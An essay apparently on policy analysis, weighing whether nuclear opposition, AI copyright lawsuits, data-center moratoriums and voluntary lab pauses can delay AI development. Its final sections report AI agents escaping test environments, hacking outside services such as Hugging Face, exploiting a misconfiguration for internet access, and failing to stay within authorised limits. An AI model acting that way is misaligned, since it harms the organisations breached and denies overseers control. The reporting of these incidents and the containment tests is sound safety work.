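France built 58 reactors to three successive designs. The first 34 typically took 65 to 90 months to build, and their cost rose only modestly. In the United States, where several manufacturers sold dozens of designs, reactors completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s construction took 150 to 200 months.

China started later, in 1987, when it began building a plant at Daya Bay with technology imported from France. That plant cost about $5,180 per kilowatt. Over the next three decades China replaced foreign components with its own, which cost about half as much, and its latest reactors cost around $1,300 per kilowatt. It now has 58 reactors. Pielke, who collects these figures, thinks China's nuclear capacity may pass America's within a decade.

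Meanwhile, American companies lost much of their expertise in building reactors. The two reactors added to Georgia's Vogtle plant cost about $35 billion, partly because the workforce had no experience after a 30-year break. Excluding interest, they cost nearly six times as much per kilowatt as the latest Chinese reactors. If a country stops building for long enough, the loss of expertise may delay it much more than the original pressure did.

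### From reactors to AI models

The American record supports Grace's view that commercial value doesn't make a technology unstoppable, but it is much weaker evidence that pressure in one country can delay a technology worldwide. Commercial reactors dated from the 1950s, so opponents were limiting the number of plants rather than postponing an invention. Closing the Shoreham plant was a complete success for someone living nearby, even if France opened another, but stopping AI development in one place would not be enough for someone who wants to delay powerful AI everywhere.

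Delay would hurt AI developers too, though less through interest. At a 10 percent rate, a six-month delay to a $10 billion data center costs about $500 million in interest. The greater danger is that customers leave for a competitor, which LILCO's customers could not easily do.

Opponents of nuclear power could contest both of the federal licenses a utility needed, one to build a reactor and another to run it. Critics of AI lack this advantage because no federal agency has to license a model before a company trains it. A court therefore can't halt a single procedure for the whole industry, as the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling did. Data centers do need local permits, which residents have begun to fight, but a developer can train a model far from its users, whereas LILCO needed its power on Long Island.

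Rivals can also learn from an AI model by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Nuclear power had little counterpart to this, because nobody can work out how to build a reactor by buying its electricity. China had to import French technology and then spend decades learning to make the parts. Distillation may make a follower in AI slow down when the leader stops, but it also keeps followers close behind, so stopping the leader causes a shorter delay.

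No country expected to gain lasting dominance by building nuclear power stations first. A utility that gave up on a reactor could burn coal instead, and the federal government could let France pull ahead without much alarm. Even so, the government tried to speed up reactor building when it thought energy supplies were at risk. In November 1973, during the oil crisis, President Nixon asked the AEC to cut the time needed to license and build a reactor from about ten years to six. A government that thought leading in AI would decide the balance of power would have a much stronger reason to override local opposition, as the NRC did at Seabrook.

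## Copyright lawsuits against AI developers

Ellen wanted donors to pay for copyright suits, but authors, newspapers and music companies have brought dozens for their own reasons. Training data looked like a weakness for every leading American developer because they had all copied enormous amounts of text without asking. A ruling from a high enough court might stop them all at once, whereas a refused building permit stops work at one site.

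American law also makes mass copying look ruinously expensive. A copyright owner who wins can ask for statutory damages without proving any loss. The court picks a sum for each work from a range in the statute, which Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle*, give as $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was intentional. Those amounts are manageable for one novel, but a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, can cover a great many books. For 100,000 books, the minimum would be $75 million and the maximum, for intentional infringement, $15 billion.

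The Copyright Act also lets a court forbid further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies. A trained model might count as a copy, because models memorise some of their training text. If so, a court could in principle order a developer to delete its main product.

The developers' main defence is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. The defence is stronger if the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, as when a reviewer quotes a novel to discuss it. Developers say they copy novels so that a model can learn how people write. Novelists answer that the model will then write books that compete with theirs.

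### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company got its books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". It later became uneasy about training on the pirated copies. In February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project, who sent an email or two to major publishers about licenses and then let the conversations lapse. He instead bought millions of printed books, many of them used, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper.

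Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each of Anthropic's uses of the books. He found that training a model on them was fair use, which he called "exceedingly transformative". He assumed that the models had memorised the books, but the authors had not claimed that Claude ever gave users an infringing copy. Scanning the printed books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies it owned with more convenient digital ones. But he found that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic had kept pirated copies even when it had decided never to train on them, and Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

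Anthropic had therefore won on the point that mattered for its future models, but it could still owe heavy damages for past piracy. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to represent everyone whose registered books were in two of the pirated collections. The final list had 482,460 works, for which statutory damages could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. Alsup refused to pause the case while Anthropic tried to appeal. Anthropic agreed to settle on August 25, about three months before the scheduled trial, according to the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) by the authors' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser.

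Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) calls this the first major AI copyright settlement. One of Ellen's critics had offered to help fund a case that could finish within six to twelve months, and this one took a year and six days to settle.

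But the settlement did not restrict training. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued in July, requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and any copies it made from them. Some authors also wanted the court to delete Anthropic's models or stop it from using scanned books for training. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, answered that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it.

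Even destroying the files probably did little to set Anthropic back. The company stated that no part of the two collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of the collections, so it presumably never released those models commercially. The settlement also does not protect Anthropic from claims over anything it did after August 25, 2025, or over its models' outputs.

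The dispute is not quite over. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog that warns authors about bad practice in publishing. Two groups of lawyers appealed over fees in August, and a class member appealed over the terms. Anthropic has 30 days from the final judgment to destroy the pirated book files, or longer if it has a legal duty to preserve them. The new suits could require it to keep the files as evidence.

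### What $1.5 billion cost Anthropic

In the week it signed the settlement, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. The $1.5 billion settlement was less than an eighth of that. It equalled 18 months of revenue at the company's January 2025 run rate, but 39 days at its February 2026 run rate. The money is due in four instalments, the last by September 2027. The total is about 0.2 percent of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing.

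A payment worth 39 days of revenue would delay a company by 39 days only if the company had to stop work until it had earned the money back. Anthropic could pay with money investors had just given it. During a slump, the same bill could have forced it to cut a training run, and the company delay would then have depended on what it chose to cut.

The lawsuit also took up staff time. The two sides held 20 depositions, and the witnesses included several of Anthropic's founders and the people in charge of its training and products. This must have been a distraction, but no public evidence shows that the case delayed a model.

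### Fair use in other courts

Thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama would flood the market for their books. He added that such copying will often be illegal and that companies will generally have to pay, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). His ruling covers only those thirteen authors, so others with better evidence could still win against Meta.

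An AI developer has since lost a fair use defense in a federal appeals court, apparently for the first time, as Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) explains. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 summaries of points of law from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. In September 2026 the court held that this use harmed a developing market for licensing such summaries as training data. But it distinguished ROSS's tool from models that generate new text, so the ruling may not help people suing OpenAI.

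ROSS is also the clearest example of a copyright suit stopping an AI company. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed early the next year. No judge had ordered it to stop, but it blamed the cost of the case. Legal fees can put a start-up out of business, but they are a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue.

The largest case, against OpenAI, is still undecided. The New York Times filed it in December 2023, and other news publishers have joined. The plaintiffs now claim that OpenAI infringed 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion, or about four months of OpenAI's revenue at its February 2026 run rate. In September OpenAI asked the judge to rule that its training was fair use, and by early November he had not done so. In December an appeals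 court revived two other media companies' claims against OpenAI, according to *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026).

Internal messages have strengthened the publishers' case. According to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, the head of ChatGPT wrote that OpenAI's products were largely a substitute for publishers' work, which bears directly on whether they harm the market for that work. Yet the Times says that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly", so even a complete victory might only require them to pay.

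### Payments, licenses and injunctions

Damages and settlements compensate copyright owners for what a developer has already done. A license is permission to use a work in the future, usually for a fee. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and the developer cannot pay to avoid it unless the copyright owner agrees.

License fees delay a developer only if it cannot afford them or the owner refuses to sell. Alsup's ruling also limits what book publishers can charge, because a developer can buy a used copy and scan it instead. The owner of a private database has a stronger position, since nobody else sells copies.

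An injunction could delay a company, but judges have been reluctant to grant one. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to bar the company from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued, because the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair. In July 2026 the High Court in Delhi refused an Indian news agency's request for interim relief against OpenAI, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026).

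Copyright owners can help defeat a fair use defence by showing that a market for licensing training data exists, and Digiday lists deals that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have made with publishers. But the same evidence gives courts a reason to refuse an injunction, because if such works have a market price, money can probably repair the harm.

The most important European ruling so far went further than the American ones. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and so contained copies of them, and that the EU's exception for data mining did not cover this. It ordered OpenAI to stop and to pay damages, though OpenAI could appeal. The reasoning matters because it treats the model itself as an infringing copy. But the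 ruling had little practical effect, since a developer can leave nine songs out of its next training run, and ChatGPT remained available in Germany.

If an American court adopted the same reasoning and ordered a developer to delete a model that had memorised thousands of books, the developer would appeal and would probably replace the model before the appeal ended. Anthropic released seven new versions of Claude between March 2023 and June 2025, about one every four months, while the Times has waited almost three years for a ruling on fair use. The order would have to cover future training as well to delay the developer much.

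How much delay that caused would depend on the material. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, or any books, by spending more on writers, engineers and electricity. An injunction against training on any copyrighted web page without permission would be far more serious, because it would remove most of the text that developers use. No court has come close to ordering that. None of the rulings described here is known to have delayed the training or release of a frontier model.

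### The argument that copyright suits help China

A week after Alsup's ruling, Hwang and Levine wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that copyright suits were an "existential threat" to American AI companies. They argued that damages could bankrupt many developers. They also argued that a duty to license everything would be impossible to meet, because nobody knows how much each source contributes to a model, millions of owners would have to accept a common price, and no central body exists to collect the money.

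Hwang and Levine wrote that China, meanwhile, is making data easier to get. Its government is setting up data exchanges, opening public records and training people to label data. Chinese rules from 2023 require developers to respect copyright, but exempt models that are not available to the Chinese public and models for research or industry. DeepSeek has reported training one of its models on books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Hwang and Levine concluded that Congress or the courts should declare training on public data legal, or the United States could lose its lead.

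The comparison with DeepSeek is less favorable to American companies than it seems, because Anthropic also downloaded a pirated collection created by Anna's Archive. That collection was one of the two in the Anthropic settlement, and unlike DeepSeek, Anthropic had to pay for downloading it.

Hwang and Levine's argument would be strong against an injunction that stopped all American training. Chinese developers would then limit the world delay, as in the formula, and a long injunction would let them take the lead. But Hwang and Levine also warn that developers could move to Japan, Singapore or Israel, which allow training on copyrighted data. A company that moved its training abroad would lose some time but might not fall behind Chinese developers. It might still face lawsuits wherever it sold its models. For example, the Delhi court decided that it could hear the case against OpenAI even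 though the company's servers were abroad, partly because ChatGPT had produced the disputed answers for users in India.

The argument is much weaker against mere payments. Hwang and Levine themselves mention deals between developers and media companies, though they doubt these could cover everything. HeadTopics' *Americans don't have to choose between our AI future and ripping off*, an opinion piece, points out that the largest AI companies are among those best able to pay. The one large settlement so far was tiny compared with Anthropic's spending on computing. That could change if the courts decide that training itself is not fair use, because every work in a training set could then give rise to a claim.

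Developers can also replace some human writing with synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training other models. This may not remove the legal risk entirely. The model that generates the text has usually learned from human writing, so a court that objected to the original copying might also object to the use of that text.

These replies also weaken the case that copyright will delay powerful AI. If developers can afford licenses and find substitutes, the suits will neither give China the lead nor hold back American companies for long.

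The government would also resist a ruling harsh enough to stop training. The Justice Department has already sided with OpenAI against the Times. It told the court that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" and that they often overlap with national security, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*. The judge could disagree, but Congress wrote the fair use rule and can change it. It would have more reason to do so if American developers had stopped training while Chinese ones continued.

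## Local and state bans on data centers

American judges have been reluctant to stop companies from training models, but hundreds of cities and counties have stopped considering new data centers. They usually adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications, while they write permanent rules.

Durham County, North Carolina, adopted a fairly typical moratorium on data centers in August 2026. According to WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026), it lasts nine months and exempts only data centers that are under 100,000 square feet, recirculate their cooling water and have no diesel generators. The city of Durham and five nearby towns and counties have moratoriums too. In May, Minneapolis halted approvals of its largest data centers for six months, and Denver halted all new ones for a year.

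*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by early August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction. Totals vary a lot because nobody keeps an official count. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods, reported that more than 100 local governments had bans or restrictions in August. The following month, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), written for a company that monitors local government meetings, counted 632.

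State governments have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature voted for a statewide ban, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She objected that it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026). New York became the first state with a moratorium in July. Governor Kathy Hochul paused environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, according to *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)*, a post by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment.

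Texas, which has more planned data center capacity than any other state, imposed two pauses. In August Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centers from connecting to the electric grid until ERCOT, the grid's operator, had audited them. On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing them permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found some construction permits still going through, and that the regulator then shut down its automated filing system. On November 3 Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Two weeks later the regulator started reviewing permits again.

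Local councils are still voting for pauses. Aurora, Colorado, adopted one on November 23 that can run until the end of September 2027. Marietta, Georgia, extended a six-month pause through 2027, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta extends data center moratorium through 2027*. On December 1, Denton, Texas, approved a pause of only 90 days. In Lubbock, also in Texas, campaigners had petitioned for an 18-month pause but settled for 90 days, which they thought would be enforceable under state law. The pause would take about another 90 days to take effect. One councilman voted against starting the process because he believed the city could use a moratorium only once and should save it until the legislature had finished, according to Texas Public Radio's *Lubbock takes first step toward data center moratorium* (2026).

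### Why residents object

Residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. One told reporters that customers, not the developer, pay when a utility improves its network for a data center (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026. In Durham, Commissioner Nida Allam said that a nine-month delay costs a company only money, while the harm to people's health and finances lasts a lifetime. But she voted against the moratorium because it exempted smaller data centers.

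*Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) notes that more than 70 percent of Americans oppose building a data center in their area, and lists AI's threat to jobs among their reasons. In an exit poll at the November elections, most voters said AI would do more harm than good, and these voters opposed data centers in their communities (CBS News, *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*). Distrust of AI therefore seems to be part of the opposition, but people who dislike AI do not necessarily want to delay its most powerful forms.

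Few officials have said they want data center bans to slow AI. Denver council member Sarah Parady came close when she said, in Denverite's *Data center moratorium gets unanimous approval in Denver* (2026), that killing massive data centers might cut off AI's "hypercharged growth" and that this "would be fine with me". She also objected that one project could use 300 million gallons of water a year.

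The motives matter because most of these complaints can be resolved without restricting AI development. A developer can install a different cooling system, pay for the grid upgrades or build somewhere else. Most of the Democrats who won governorships in November had campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs rather than on stopping them, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026). They resemble neighbors of a coal plant who would be satisfied if the plant moved.

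### The SemiAnalysis audit

In October SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, compared the moratoriums with its records of thousands of projects. It published the results on X, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes them. The firm found more than 300 local moratoriums, and about 21 gigawatts (GW) of planned capacity in areas under some kind of ban. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SemiAnalysis expected the bans to delay about 2.3 GW of this capacity, in only three projects. Local bans accounted for about 1.5 GW of the delay and New York's order for the other 0.8 GW.

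By the firm's reasoning, a moratorium changes a project's delivery date only if all of these conditions hold:

- The moratorium covers the piece of land in question.
- It comes into force before the developer has its approvals, because a moratorium does not revoke existing ones.
- It is still in force when the developer needs the next approval.
- It covers the proposed use, and the developer can't redesign the project to avoid it.
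- Nothing else, such as a lawsuit or a wait for equipment, was going to hold the project up for just as long.

NorthPoint, a developer in Pennsylvania, met all of them. A township adopted its pause before NorthPoint had filed for the special zoning permission it needed, so local approval has slipped to 2027. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project. SpaceX avoided a moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, because the city had removed the site from its limits. Michigan has 45 local moratoriums, but they affect almost no planned capacity, and Google's campus there is on land already zoned for data processing.

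Aurora's November vote to pause new data centers shows how much timing matters. That evening, the mayor announced that Vantage Data Centers had dropped a 500-megawatt project after months of protest. But Microsoft had filed for another data center hours before the pause took effect, and the city left land in the east open to future projects, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*.

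### From gigawatts to AI progress

SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of American data center capacity in 2027. This must mean capacity added that year rather than the total in operation, because the firm says 22 GW of it is under construction and builders are preparing sites for the other 16 GW. Another research firm, IIR Energy, expects about 37 GW to start operating in 2027. At 38 GW a year, builders would add 2.3 GW in about 22 days.

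Some forecasts are lower than IIR Energy's 38 GW. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* cites SynMax, a data firm, which expects completions in the low 20s of gigawatts because by August builders had not begun clearing land for more than half of IIR Energy's total. ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД*, a Russian summary of research by the investment bank Jefferies, reports that the bank considers 15 to 20 GW a year realistic. If builders complete only 15 GW a year, 2.3 GW is 56 days of construction. But in that case some of the 2.3 GW would probably have been late without a moratorium, so the bans would have caused only part of the delay.

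Losing even 22 days of building would set AI progress back by less than 22 days, because developers use data centers both to train models and to run them for customers, and can move computing power between the two. Suppose a company has 5 GW and uses 2 GW of it for training. It wants 3 GW for a four-month training run, but its new 1 GW site will be six months late. It could take 1 GW away from its customers, lose some revenue and finish the run on schedule. If it trained on 2 GW instead, the run would take about six months, so the six-month construction delay would delay the model by at most two months.

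The effect of delaying a data center also depends on whether chips or buildings are scarcer. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes shortages of advanced chips and memory. If chips are scarcer, their owner can install them in another data center, and a delay at one site won't reduce total computing power. But buildings may become scarcer, and a delay would then leave chips idle. Chris Bryant, a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, warns that AI companies could end up with more chips than they have room for.

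Better training methods also make models more capable. Researchers can keep looking for them while a data center is delayed, although their experiments need computing power too.

Computing power still matters. Chiam and colleagues write that Anthropic added $6 billion to its run rate in February 2026 and would have added more with more computing power. A ban that delayed a large part of the country's data center construction would therefore hurt AI developers, but the existing bans are too small to do that.

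### Higher counts

Other researchers give much larger figures for delays. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that quarter. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* puts the figure for all of 2025 at $156 billion. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, estimated in February that 30 to 50 percent of the projects due to open in 2026 would be late or might never open. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, gives Sightline's total as 140 projects needing 16 GW.

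These figures measure different things. Data Center Watch includes projects that opponents stopped without a moratorium, for example by persuading a council to refuse permission. It also reports announced investment rather than lost capacity. If a developer withdrew a planned $10 billion campus after protests and built it in the next county three months later, a total of disrupted investment would include the full $10 billion, although the campus would only have been delayed by three months.

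Sightline counts delays from any cause. Sims' *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* lists shortages of power and electrical equipment as the main causes. Most delayed projects are eventually built. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline was tracking only nine cancellations.

The rival counts also differ over which projects were ever likely to open on time. In a SemiAnalysis article, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline takes announcements too seriously. They cite, for example, Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW were due to open in 2026. Satellite images showed no construction, and the developer's website had little more than a contact button. Sightline thought builders were working on only about 5 GW of the American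 capacity due in 2026, whereas Knuhtsen and colleagues say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than that under construction.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this dispute. It sells forecasts to cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors through its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which the article criticising Sightline repeatedly advertises. Some of these customers would be glad to hear that bans are failing. But they also use the forecasts to make expensive decisions, so SemiAnalysis would lose business if its numbers were often wrong. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check its judgments about individual projects without paying for the data. Data Center Watch also sells its project-level data.

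Two other sources suggest that the audit is roughly right. Rystad Energy's own forecast is about 1 GW of delay nationwide if Texas does not impose another pause. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, which summarises a property company's figures, reports that construction in the main North American markets reached a record in the first half of 2026, up nearly 25 percent in a year.

The audit covers only moratoriums, but residents can also delay a data center without one. The best example is Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing as part of OpenAI's Stargate program. Oracle planned to power the campus with on-site gas turbines, whose expected emissions were just below the limit for stricter regulation. The state received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing. Oracle switched to fuel cells, but these also needed gas from a new pipeline. In March a state agency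 refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle had told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it to get its first power in 2029.

OpenAI's campus has been delayed by at least a year and a half, which is more serious than anything the moratoriums have achieved. Unfinished permits, a missing pipeline and organised opponents together caused the delay. OpenAI can use other sites in the meantime, and Knuhtsen and colleagues think opponents rarely slow such a well-funded project.

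### Ways around a ban

Large developers own or control land in several places, so they can drop one site and use another. They often withdraw a proposal before a formal vote, partly to avoid giving opponents a public victory that other counties could cite. They can then move to a friendlier county, submit a different design or choose land outside a city's limits. Some developers have also sued over refusals. After a trip to Michigan and Ohio, Archie Hall of The Economist guessed that moratoriums affect where data centers are built more than whether they are built, according to Tom's Hardware.

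They can also avoid the electric grid. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect on-site generators to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028, mainly because utilities take too long to connect them. On-site power could protect a project from a ban on new grid connections, but it didn't help in Texas this autumn because the state also stopped issuing the air permits that on-site gas generators need.

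A developer can avoid American councils by building abroad, but it can still face local opposition there. The Week reports that Google had to halt work on two data centers in Finland after an outcry led to an environmental review.

### What would delay construction

SemiAnalysis thinks moratoriums could delay the build-out if they became "materially more widespread and restrictive". Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, who co-wrote the audit, said the firm would worry about a strict statewide ban that also covered data centers with their own power, and cited Texas. The audit left out the Texas permit pause, which was still in force at the time.

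That pause is over, and SpaceX has already received an air permit for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, its company town near Brownsville, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The hold on new grid connections remains. By early November, ERCOT had received answers from 93 percent of the 465 projects in its audit. It is due to report its findings on December 10 to the state's utility commission, which is due to discuss them on December 17.

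Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from January 19 until the legislature passes protections. The legislative session ends on May 31. Rystad Energy assumes that new rules would take effect in September 2027 and that the pause would delay about 3 GW, or half as much if developers hurry to get some permits beforehand. The amount delayed would rise to 7 GW if agencies were slow to approve projects afterwards, and to more than 10 GW if the pause lasted another year.

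Rystad Energy expects the United States to add 121 GW of data center capacity from 2027 to 2030, or about 30 GW a year. At that pace, 3 GW takes about five weeks to build and 10 GW about four months. Most of the delayed capacity would still be running by the end of 2030. Even in a four-month shortfall, a developer with enough capacity elsewhere could overtake those affected.

Hinojosa could also end her pause early, as Abbott's regulators did. A national ban would be harder to escape, but Morgan Stanley expects the federal government to support construction because a ban would weaken the country against China, according to Fortune (2026). The bank thinks the main constraint is the accumulation of local decisions, which federal policy can't control. The federal government overcame local resistance to the Seabrook reactor partly because a federal agency licensed it, but states and local councils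 decide zoning for data centers.

Bans may have a larger effect on projects that nobody has started. Developers added over 60 GW of new capacity to their plans in the third quarter of 2025 and 36 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures published by the American Public Power Association. Fear of local opposition may have deterred some developers, but much of what they had announced was speculative anyway. In Texas, requests to connect to the grid had reached 410 GW by April, nearly five times the state's record demand.

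Rystad Energy thinks new charges for reserving grid capacity will have a more lasting effect than the pauses. From January, Virginia will require new customers to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1 GW data center. Small developers without a tenant yet may give up, but the largest technology companies can afford the collateral and may then have less competition for power.

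## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, although no court or regulator had ordered them to. The pauses give a rough idea of what a leading developer loses by stopping and what its rivals do in the meantime. They came a few months after Anthropic dropped a promise to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

### Anthropic's changed promise

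Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic published the first version in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies.

A new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company has to delay its models in only two situations:

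- Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

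A highly capable model is roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay if it builds such a model while a careless competitor is close behind.

In effect, Anthropic has promised to wait only as long as waiting would delay AI for everybody, so the promise lapses once a rival is about to catch up. This position is coherent, but the promise would do little to delay AI if Anthropic's lead is short. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead, and it admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to do so.

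Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned away from safety and towards competitiveness, and one company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements alone. To support the third reason, it cited a report in which the research institute RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

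Someone at Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to the post, the old policy had always let Anthropic drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though readers could easily think it was binding. Even so, the old policy was public and fairly simple, so campaigners and employees could have accused Anthropic of breaking it, whereas the new one is much harder to break.

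Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause when its policy doesn't require it to. The policy now states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such situations to make its models safer.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked the remaining work one project at a time.

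OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, which follows pretraining on an enormous body of text and other data, a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it earns. OpenAI announced the halt on August 18, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, and OpenAI restarted it on August 28.

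OpenAI's second reason for caution was that Astra, its next model, might have dangerous hacking abilities. It disclosed this on August 7 and told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously slowed the release of one of its own models over such abilities.

Astra came out on September 3, six days after the large run restarted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 chips. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged delaying parts of the model's development and release, but did not say how long the delay lasted. The run OpenAI had paused was for later versions of Astra, so any delay from the pause would affect those versions.

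OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models and stopped most of its internal use of them. It resumed on October 1, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, which is probably a mistake, since it doesn't fit the 11-day count. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some escaped through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed.

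In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a finished model is different from pausing training, because OpenAI has already reached whatever capabilities the model has. Customers have to wait, but powerful AI need not arrive later. The decision could still delay it indirectly, since rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use.

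### Anthropic's pauses

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked about 141,000 records of its own models' tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks in the simulated environments it considered riskier.

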